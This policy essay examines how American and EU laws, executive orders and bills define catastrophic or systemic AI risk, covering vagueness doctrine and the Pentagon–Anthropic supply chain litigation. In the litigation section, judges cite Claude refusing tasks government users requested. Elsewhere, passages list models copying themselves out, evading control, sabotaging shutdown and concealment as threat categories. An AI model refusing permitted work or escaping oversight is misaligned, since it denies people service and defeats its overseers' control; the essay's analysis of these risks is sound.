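The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* sets the highest threshold in American law. Congress passed it as part of the defense authorization act for 2023, according to Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilization, or set it back, on a global scale. It treats existential risk, the potential for human extinction, separately.

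The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*, a guide to the Act, lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies among the threats it covers.

The definition would be almost impossible to apply as a trigger. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet historians could still disagree about whether it set civilization back. This ambiguity hardly matters for a planning duty, but it would be a serious problem if a company needed a permit for any model that posed a global catastrophic risk.

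The 2013 order and the 2022 Act use "catastrophic" differently. Under section 9 of the order, a catastrophe can be regional, but under the Act it has to damage civilization worldwide. A bill that referred to "catastrophic risk" without defining it could plausibly mean either, and the events covered might differ in scale by a factor of thousands or more.

### AI bills that borrow the language

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have used national security as the test for a ban. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. An Under Secretary of Commerce could have prohibited deployment of a model that posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological,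 nuclear or cyber risks "to national security". Anyone who knowingly defied a ban would have faced up to ten years in prison. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, now lists the bill as defunct.

The bill's most useful idea was to have the Under Secretary measure, as a baseline, how well a person could create one of the listed threats without access to a covered frontier model. Developers would then have tested whether their models increased the risk. The Center for AI Policy's phrase "substantially accelerate" has no such baseline.

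A baseline shows whether risk has risen, but someone still has to decide how much of a rise is too much. The bill left that to the Under Secretary's scoring rubrics and to the word "insufficiently". Because the baseline assumed no access to any covered model, a new model could also score above it while offering nothing that ten released models didn't already offer. The Under Secretary could then have banned the new model without making anyone safer.

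The House amendment with the closed list of weapons, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), came from Representative Latta of Ohio in June 2026. Its infrastructure clause protects the same interests as the 2001 statute, but "significant" replaces "debilitating", and the harm can come from a disruption, a degradation, an impairment or a loss of operational control. This wording describes an event, so it avoids the main weakness of the 2001 definition. The amendment does not define critical infrastructure, so a court would probably use the 2001 definition.

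The amendment's definition determines which security risks AI companies would be allowed to coordinate on. Companies that exchange information about a covered risk, or agree to delay a model because of one, would have a defense under antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to coordinate in this way. Companies that agree on a delay would first have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing.

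This reverses the usual incentives, because a developer facing a ban wants "significant" defined narrowly, while one seeking an antitrust exemption wants it defined broadly. A loose definition would protect cautious companies, but it might also protect companies that want to hold back a cheap rival product. The amendment deals with this danger mostly by requiring a company to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. The government can also ask a court to stop conduct that it considers unreasonably anticompetitive. Judging motive is probably easier than measuring a hypothetical blackout, but two honest companies still wouldn't know whether the risk that worries them is big enough to qualify.

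Other clauses don't consider the size of the harm. An AI system counts as a covered risk if it is vulnerable to unauthorized copying for the benefit of a "covered nation", a group that includes China and Russia, even if nobody shows that the copy would hurt anyone. A separate clause, on systems that a covered nation steals or develops, does require a "significant threat to the national security", but unlike the classification order, it doesn't grade the damage or require anyone to describe it.

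The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Warner introduced in July 2026, uses the vague phrase "serious risk" to define a frontier model and has no compute threshold. A model qualifies if it shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose such a risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The bill takes its definition of critical infrastructure directly from the 2001 statute.

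This definition attaches the risk to the task. A model that is good at finding software flaws would seem to qualify whoever uses it and whatever safeguards its developer had added, even though finding flaws is a serious risk when a criminal does it and a public service when a bank's own engineers do it. "Could be modified" widens the class further, because a developer can retrain many currently harmless models to do something worse.

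An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, made up of government appointees and outside experts, would develop technical evaluations to determine which capabilities qualify. Leaving this to the board is sensible because it could update its tests as models improve. But providers' duties would apply even before the board had developed those tests. A provider would have to register a frontier model before release and give the National Security Agency access to it, including its weights, at least 21 days in advance. Missing the access deadline could cost the provider at least $100,000 a day, after a week's notice to comply.

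The registry would have to exist within 90 days of enactment, but the board would have 120 days to hold its first meeting. A developer planning a release in those first months would have to judge for itself whether its model excelled at seriously risky tasks. The providers of the largest models would probably register everything to be safe, but the choice would be harder for a smaller company with a good coding model.

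The bill defines AI safety and security incidents as events that "materially increase" certain risks, and it does require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish nonbinding criteria and examples for that phrase within 180 days. Similar worked examples for "serious risk" would take little effort and would help developers until the board had its evaluations ready.

### A threshold set in secret

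President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold, set by the director of the NSA, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

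Because the process is classified, the public can't tell how many models the threshold covers. The threshold may well be precise; for example, officials could be using a score on a set of hacking tasks that any two testers would calculate the same way. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the classification may limit transparency and that the government would have some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation.

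Secrecy has some advantages. Attackers would learn from a published set of hacking tasks what the government thinks is possible, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. A developer can ask whether its own model qualifies, so the companies most affected don't have to guess. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it doesn't give developers the right to reconsideration that infrastructure owners have under the 2013 order.

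The arrangement is tolerable mainly because it's voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly bars reading this section to authorize a mandatory license or permit. A legislature that wanted to penalize companies for crossing the threshold would have to define it clearly enough for them to know where it is.

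The order's threshold is based only on cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order also doesn't tie the threshold to any amount of damage. Someone at the NSA presumably has a view about how much harm a model at the threshold could do, but readers can't check it.

### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on the model.

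This definition is much broader than anything in the American texts. Read literally, it requires an impact on the market, which can result from, among other things, a threat to public health or a model's reach alone, even if nobody is injured. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples ranging from major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors to the spread of discriminatory content. A model that helps release nerve gas and a model that spreads prejudice through thousands of hiring tools could both pose systemic risks.

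A model can enter the regulated class before anyone has estimated its risk. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to belong to that class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. A provider therefore knows when its duties begin without having to interpret "significant impact".

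The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Annex XIII doesn't weight the criteria and gives only one figure. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Business users are easy to count, but their number measures popularity, and a harmless bookkeeping model could reach 10,000. The Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria before designating such a model.

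The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models add more compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. These thresholds determine who has duties under the Act, but they don't further specify how much harm counts as systemic risk.

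The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives "systemic risk" more content. Its safety chapter, also from 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

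Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but the list makes the working meaning of "systemic risk" much closer to the American bills than a reader would expect from Article 3(65).

The Code then requires each signatory to define measurable tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable. The tiers must be based on capabilities, though a company may add estimates of risk. Each company chooses what to measure and where to set the thresholds, so two companies could make opposite decisions about the same model. For example, one developer could set its critical tier at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, while another could set it at a model that helps an expert design a new one.

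### What counts as a serious incident?

The AI Act is more exact about harm that has already happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
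- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough for an incident to count as serious, far below the figure of 50 in SB 53. The low threshold makes sense because it triggers a report. Providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. If they reported only disasters, the regulator would learn very little between them.

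The infrastructure clause is narrow because it requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible, and engineers eventually reverse nearly every blackout. A week without power across a region would be serious by any ordinary standard, but the provider could argue that it wasn't irreversible once power returned. The clause on deaths would cover many such cases, since a week without power usually kills someone, but it might not cover a long outage with no casualties. A drafter could avoid the problem by writing "serious or irreversible".

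The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 EU directive, which covers assets, facilities, equipment, networks and systems necessary to provide an essential service. Unlike the American definition, it starts from the service that people need, which makes a failure somewhat easier to recognize because the service stops. The definition doesn't specify how many people must lose the service, or for how long.

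"Serious harm to property" has no minimum sum, so officials could disagree about whether a warehouse fire costing €2 million qualifies. The clause on fundamental rights does not require the breach to be serious.

The definition also leaves out some of the events that most worry safety researchers. The theft of a model's weights, for example, doesn't by itself kill anyone or stop a service. The Code of Practice fills this gap by requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out of the developer's control. Initial reports are due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. These deadlines rank the events by urgency, which doesn't always match severity.

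### What the existing numbers measure

Several of these texts contain figures, but few of the figures measure harm.

| Text | Words for the harm | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e) | "debilitating impact" | None |
| Executive Order 13636, section 9 | "catastrophic regional or national effects" | None |
| Executive Order 13526 | "damage" to "exceptionally grave damage" | None for harm |
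| Romney bill, 2024 | "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security | 10^26 operations |
| Latta amendment, 2026 | "significant impact", "significant threat" | None |
| Warner bill, 2026 | "serious risk" | 21 days' access before release |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; the test is cyber capability | Threshold set in a classified process |
| AI Act, systemic risk | "significant impact" | 10^25 FLOP; 10,000 business users |
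| AI Act, serious incident | "serious and irreversible disruption", "serious harm" | One death |

Of these texts, only the EU's definition of a serious incident specifies a number of victims, which is one death. None specifies an amount of economic loss, the length of an outage or the probability of harm. "Could reasonably" and "reasonably foreseeable" exclude remote possibilities, but they don't establish whether a 1 in 1,000 chance counts.

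Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to cut off power to 300,000 homes for two days, causing $200 million in losses and no deaths. The substations may be critical infrastructure under the 2001 statute, but that wouldn't settle whether the outage was severe enough to count. Under the Latta amendment, lawyers could argue either way about whether it had a "significant impact" on national economic security. An EU regulator would probably have to rely on the clause about property, because the disruption was serious but reversible. The utility could report the number of homes and the hours without power within a week, but none of these definitions uses either figure.

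## Can a law be too vague to enforce, and when is vagueness useful?

American courts can refuse to enforce a law because its wording is too vague, though they seldom do. This doctrine, called void for vagueness, comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court's standard statement of it is in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). A law must give an ordinary person a reasonable chance to know what it forbids, and it must give police, prosecutors and judges clear enough standards to prevent arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement.

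Rockford, Illinois, prosecuted Richard Grayned under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session after he joined a demonstration outside a high school. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance even though it set no decibel level, because people could judge a noise by whether it interrupted nearby classes. The phrase "major security risk" gives developers no comparable test for a model.

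Courts apply the vagueness test less strictly to economic regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a rule that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. The Court upheld the rule, reasoning that businesses plan ahead, can read the law before they act, and can often ask officials what it means. It added that courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil or when the government must prove that the defendant acted knowingly, but less when a law threatens a constitutional right such as free speech.

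Most of these factors favor an AI statute. Frontier developers are few, employ lawyers, and could ask an agency about a model before releasing it. But the looser test would be harder to rely on if the statute carried prison sentences or if courts treated publishing a model as speech.

### An uncertain risk of an uncertain size

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law's definition of a violent felony, a catch-all for conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegal gun possession if the defendant had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes.

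Courts had to apply that phrase to the crime in general and ignore what the defendant had done. For burglary, a judge would have to decide whether the typical burglar enters an empty house by day or an occupied one at night. The judge would then estimate how likely someone was to get hurt and compare the estimate with a threshold that Congress had described only as "serious". In his opinion for the case, Justice Scalia objected to combining an uncertain method of estimating risk with an uncertain amount of risk. The Court had tried to make sense of the clause in four cases since 2007.

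*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended this reasoning to a clause on crimes that by their nature involve a "substantial risk" of physical force. The government had used the clause to try to deport a lawful resident with two burglary convictions. Five justices refused to apply a looser test just because deportation is a civil matter. A developer ordered to withdraw its main product might make a similar argument, although losing a product is much less severe than losing the right to live in a country.

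The phrase "could pose major security risks" has the same two gaps, since it leaves open how to estimate the risk and how much risk counts as major. But the Court in *Johnson* expressly declined to question the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A jury in a reckless driving case considers a particular car on a particular road. Officials ruling on a frontier model would likewise have a real system and its test results to examine, so a court would probably uphold most uses of the phrase.

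Some uses come closer to the clause in *Johnson*. The high-concern tier in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill covers any system with a capability that "could pose" major security risks. If officials considered the capability by itself, they would have to imagine its typical user, who might be a pharmacist or a terrorist, which is much like imagining the typical burglar. Drafters could avoid most of this problem by telling officials to assess the model as the developer released it, with its actual safeguards and users. Officials would still be predicting what strangers might do later, whereas the jury considers a risk that the driver has already taken.

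Specifying a number of deaths would close only one of the gaps, because officials would still need a way to estimate the risk.

### Delegation and deference

A law that is clear enough to enforce may still give too much of Congress's power to an agency. The Constitution requires Congress to set an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, but this test has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a statute for delegating too much power since the 1930s.

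In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers attacked a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, partly because Congress had set no limit on how much the Federal Communications Commission could collect for it. The Court upheld the fund 6–3. It held that an instruction to raise a "sufficient" amount barred the agency from raising too little or too much. It refused to require a numerical cap because Congress could meet that requirement with an absurdly high figure. *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is even closer to the problem of AI risk, because the Court held there that Congress may tell an agency to limit a harm without specifying how much of it is too much.

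Congress can let an agency decide how large a risk must be to count as a major security risk, but it must give more guidance when the agency's power is broader, and a power to halt an industry is very broad. *Touby v. United States* (1991) is a rough guide to how much guidance is enough for an emergency power. The Court unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power to ban a new drug temporarily, with criminal penalties, when necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". That phrase is hardly more precise than "imminent major security risk", but the Attorney General had to consider listed factors, such as the pattern of abuse, and the ban normally expired after a year.

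For 40 years before *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. That decision requires judges to interpret the wording themselves. If an AI agency announced that "major" meant 20 deaths, a judge would first ask whether Congress had given it the power to define the word. If so, the judge would check only that the agency had stayed within its authority and explained its choice. If not, the judge would have to find the best reading of "major", and a dictionary wouldn't help in choosing between 20 deaths and 2,000. Drafters who want the agency to set the threshold should say so in the statute.

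Courts defer more to the government when it invokes national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a security clearance case, the Supreme Court said that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs unless Congress has provided otherwise. After *Loper Bright*, a judge may owe an agency no deference about what "national security risk" means but a great deal about whether a particular company poses one. Those questions are hard to separate when the term is open-ended.

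### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic has put this problem before two courts, which reached opposite results. Anthropic's usage policy barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". After negotiations failed, Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which allows the Pentagon to exclude the company's products from defense work.

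Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar wording. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law, refers instead to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Neither definition specifies how much damage must be at stake.

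On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). She held that section 3252 targets covert acts, not open disagreements about contract terms. The statute required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available, but he asserted this without any sign that anyone had considered them. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. Anthropic had no access to its models once the military had deployed them, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

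The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition required a bad motive, so a supplier could be a risk because of what it did, whatever its reasons.

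The majority also relied on evidence of Claude's behavior. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They thought the department could reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited.

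Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading automatically makes a contractor a security threat if it can enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The split is partly due to differences between the statutes. The Pentagon stressed that they differ in authority, scope and process, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The phrase "any person" is also broader than "an adversary". But the judges also differed on deference. In April, the appeals panel refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military procurement during a conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The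 same panel called what counts as a supply chain risk a novel and difficult question, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, published his statement. The argument is reasonable, since a commander needs to know whether a system will work. But that is a better reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier than to label Anthropic a security threat. Judge Lin agreed that the department was free to switch, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

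The case was still open as of November 20, 2026. The designation under section 4713 remained in force, but the California court had permanently blocked the one under section 3252 (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

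A harm threshold, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, wouldn't have settled this dispute, because the judges disagreed about whether openly refusing a use counts as manipulation, which depends on the kind of conduct rather than the amount of harm. But a threshold might have improved the government's reasoning. If the statute had required officials to find that Claude was likely enough to cause a certain amount of damage, they would have had to identify which system might fail and what would follow. Judge Lin found that a single four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale.

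### What open wording costs

When people can't tell where a legal line falls, they often stay far away from it. When Hegseth announced the designation in February, he said that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Law firms suggested that contractors might want to reconsider their relationship with the company. The government later conceded that no statute authorized such a broad ban, but a contractor that had dropped Claude by then would already have borne the cost of switching.

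Another case of overcompliance followed in June. According to the Cato Institute, the government issued an export control directive suspending foreign nationals' use of two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was so complex that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. This wasn't purely a problem of vagueness, since "foreign national" is fairly clear. The Cato Institute objected more to the evaluation behind the order, which it considered obscure and debatable, and a developer can't fix a model to meet an unexplained standard.

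Overcompliance can also make AI less safe. Seventeen former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation". Their filing is advocacy for one side, but a developer that wants defense contracts does now have a reason to build in fewer restrictions.

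A vague law makes selective enforcement harder to prove, because officials can describe almost any decision as an application of it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had unusually good evidence of it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Many other suppliers could also have changed their software without detection, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic differed from them mainly in asking questions and publicly defending its refusal. A figure for expected harm wouldn't prevent officials from singling out a critic, but the critic's lawyers could use it to show that a rival with the same figure had not been designated.

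Vague triggers can delay action as well. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and left an agency to work out the details. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law. The proposal has a similar gap because its provisions on model evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", which it never defines.

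An official who thinks a model probably poses a "major" risk may still wait for one more test if they expect a lawsuit over what "major" means. The developer may release a dangerous model during the delay.

### The case for open wording

The best argument for open wording is that legislators can't list harms nobody has thought of. A statute that covered only biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks would give officials no power to act on a fourth danger, however obvious it became. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to address this in its proposal for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Developers would assess five kinds of risk, the regulator could add others, and an emergency power would cover threats that emerge faster than officials can update the standards.

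American law has long used open wording, sometimes in statutes that carry criminal penalties. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts "in restraint of trade", and courts have applied that phrase to industries that didn't exist when Congress wrote it. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Act was too vague to support a prosecution. Justice Holmes observed that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. A more detailed statute from 1890 would probably have focused on railroads and oil and needed frequent amendment since.

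Vague wording is harder to evade than a compute or benchmark threshold, which a developer can stop just short of. If the law refers to dangerous capabilities, the developer can't be sure where the law starts to apply, so it has a reason to reduce the danger itself. The developer may also hesitate to design a model around a loophole if a judge could later consider why it was designed that way.

Finally, officials who have examined 20 frontier models will know more than the legislators who wrote the law before those models existed. ARI proposes that the regulator regularly revise its safety standards, using developers' research and the results of earlier examinations, without ever lowering the public's margin of safety. Congress might take years to make the same changes, or never make them.

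These arguments are strong, but they don't all apply to the size of the harm. A numerical threshold such as "more than 100 deaths" can cover unforeseen dangers, including weapons nobody has invented, as long as the statute doesn't limit it to a closed list of causes. Evasion is also less of a problem, because a developer can't train a model to cause harm just below the threshold. The developer could still underestimate the harm on purpose, but it could do that under a vague standard too.

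Vague wording is still useful for unforeseen harms that a threshold of deaths or dollars would miss, such as a rigged election or the loss of control over a weapons system that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A drafter could keep the numerical threshold for the harms it fits and add a catch-all for others of similar gravity, accepting some vagueness there.

Antitrust law is also an imperfect precedent. Over more than a century, courts have decided enough cases to give "restraint of trade" a fairly definite meaning. Agreements to fix prices, for example, lead almost automatically to liability. A law on AI catastrophes may never produce enough cases for courts to clarify its terms in the same way.

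The case for agencies that learn depends on how they revise their standards. Khan points out that an "adaptive" institution is also a discretionary one, and that the most technically capable company will always be well placed to influence it. Her remedy is ordinary federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its choice. This takes time, but it lets the agency learn in public and gives developers a definite rule to follow in the meantime.

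### How much vagueness each use can bear

Vagueness is least acceptable in laws that carry criminal penalties, because the constitutional test is strictest there and a person shouldn't go to prison for misjudging a word that officials couldn't define either. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and the government can fine them for violating it. But when an employer's willful violation kills a worker, the criminal penalty applies only if the employer broke a specific standard, rule or order. An AI statute could likewise impose fines for breaching a broadly worded duty of care and prison only for willfully violating a published rule or a written order.

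A law that lets the government ban a model's release or refuse it a permit needs to be nearly as precise as a criminal law. Either decision can destroy a company, and the developer needs to know in advance what would make a model acceptable. An agency can supply some of that precision by rule if Congress gives it the authority and a principle to follow.

A law authorizing emergency orders can be somewhat vague about the kind of harm, because the power is meant for dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee. Congress has to compensate with firm limits on everything else, which the emergency power in the Center for AI Policy's model bill mostly lacks. Under ARI's proposal, only senior officials in named offices could issue an order, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The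 proposal doesn't define "severe", but a mistaken order would do much less damage over three days than over a year.

Judges can also enforce such limits. Goldberg (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* that on December 4 the D.C. Circuit refused to reconsider a decision voiding an emergency order to keep a Michigan coal plant open. So the government can't assume courts will accept whatever it calls an emergency.

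Vagueness is more acceptable in reporting duties, especially if the statute gives examples and is lenient about honest misjudgments, because a missed report may hide the early signs of a disaster while an unnecessary one wastes some time. The statute still needs to state clearly when failing to report is penalized.

Vagueness causes the fewest problems in duties to plan for or assess risks. If Congress tells an agency to prepare for "catastrophic" AI risks, officials can plan for disasters of several sizes without deciding which ones count as catastrophic. A law requiring developers to look for "major" risks can be almost as vague, as long as it penalizes them for failing to look and not for defining "major" differently from the regulator.

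## How have American AI laws and bills put numbers on catastrophe?

American drafters began putting figures on AI catastrophe in 2024, and most have since settled on more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. California adopted these figures in SB 53 in 2025. New York copied them in early 2026, and the sponsors of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, did the same that July. Another House bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses 10 deaths or $100 million and can also apply to events that hurt nobody.

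| Text | Size of harm | Routes | Causal link | Main exclusions | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | "Mass casualties" or, on some routes, at least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited oversight; harms of "comparable severity" | "Caused or materially enabled" | Information an ordinary person could find elsewhere | Safeguards, shutdown capability, audits, release ban | Vetoed in September 2024 |
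| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and listed crimes; evading control | "Materially contribute" | Public information; lawful federal activity; falls in share value | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | CBRN weapons; unsupervised crimes | "Caused or materially enabled" | Some harm that other people inflict | Safety protocol, incident reports, release ban | Amended before taking effect |
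| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | As in SB 53 | Adds cyber weapons; covers weapons help that is "not publicly available" | "Materially contribute" | As in SB 53 | Framework, outside verification, emergency orders | House bill of July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | At least 10 deaths or $100 million, or no harm at all | Unintended conduct; sabotage of a shutdown; concealment; loss of control | "Causes" | Events during structured testing | Incident reports, shutdown orders | House bill of July 2026 |

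### "Mass casualties" and $500 million

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" without giving a number of victims. A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon qualified if it caused "mass casualties". A cyberattack on critical infrastructure qualified if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The same threshold applied to serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. A final clause covered other grave harms to public safety and security that were of "comparable severity".

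The bill didn't define "mass casualties". Emergency services often use the phrase for an event that overwhelms local ambulances and hospitals, which a bus crash can do in a small town. A developer could reasonably have assumed that the legislature meant something much worse, but would have had to guess how much worse.

The $500 million figure didn't apply to weapons, so a radioactive bomb that injured nobody but made a business district unusable for years might have caused billions of dollars in damage without meeting the weapons clause. The clause on harms of comparable severity would probably have covered it. "Comparable severity" is vague, but unlike "major", it lets a judge compare the case with other harms.

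Developers' duties under SB 1047 depended on this definition of critical harm. They would have had to take reasonable measures to prevent such harm and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it, according to *SB 53* (September 2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. These objections concerned which models the law should cover, so the veto gave drafters no guidance on whether $500 million was too low or "mass casualties" too vague.

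### SB 53, phrase by phrase

In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that relies mostly on disclosure. The bill's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines catastrophic risk.

The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that no careful developer could have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial ones. The definition sets no probability for either, so a developer that puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 must decide for itself whether that is material.

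The risk has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which includes models the company hasn't released. The definition needs to cover these because a developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and thieves can steal stored weights.

The model must "materially contribute" to the harm. It doesn't have to be the main cause, so a risk can still meet the definition when a terrorist makes the decision to release a pathogen. But the statute doesn't specify how much help is material. Suppose a chatbot saves an experienced chemist two weeks on a six-month weapons project. The state could argue that the chemist relied on the help, and the developer could reply that the attack would have happened anyway.

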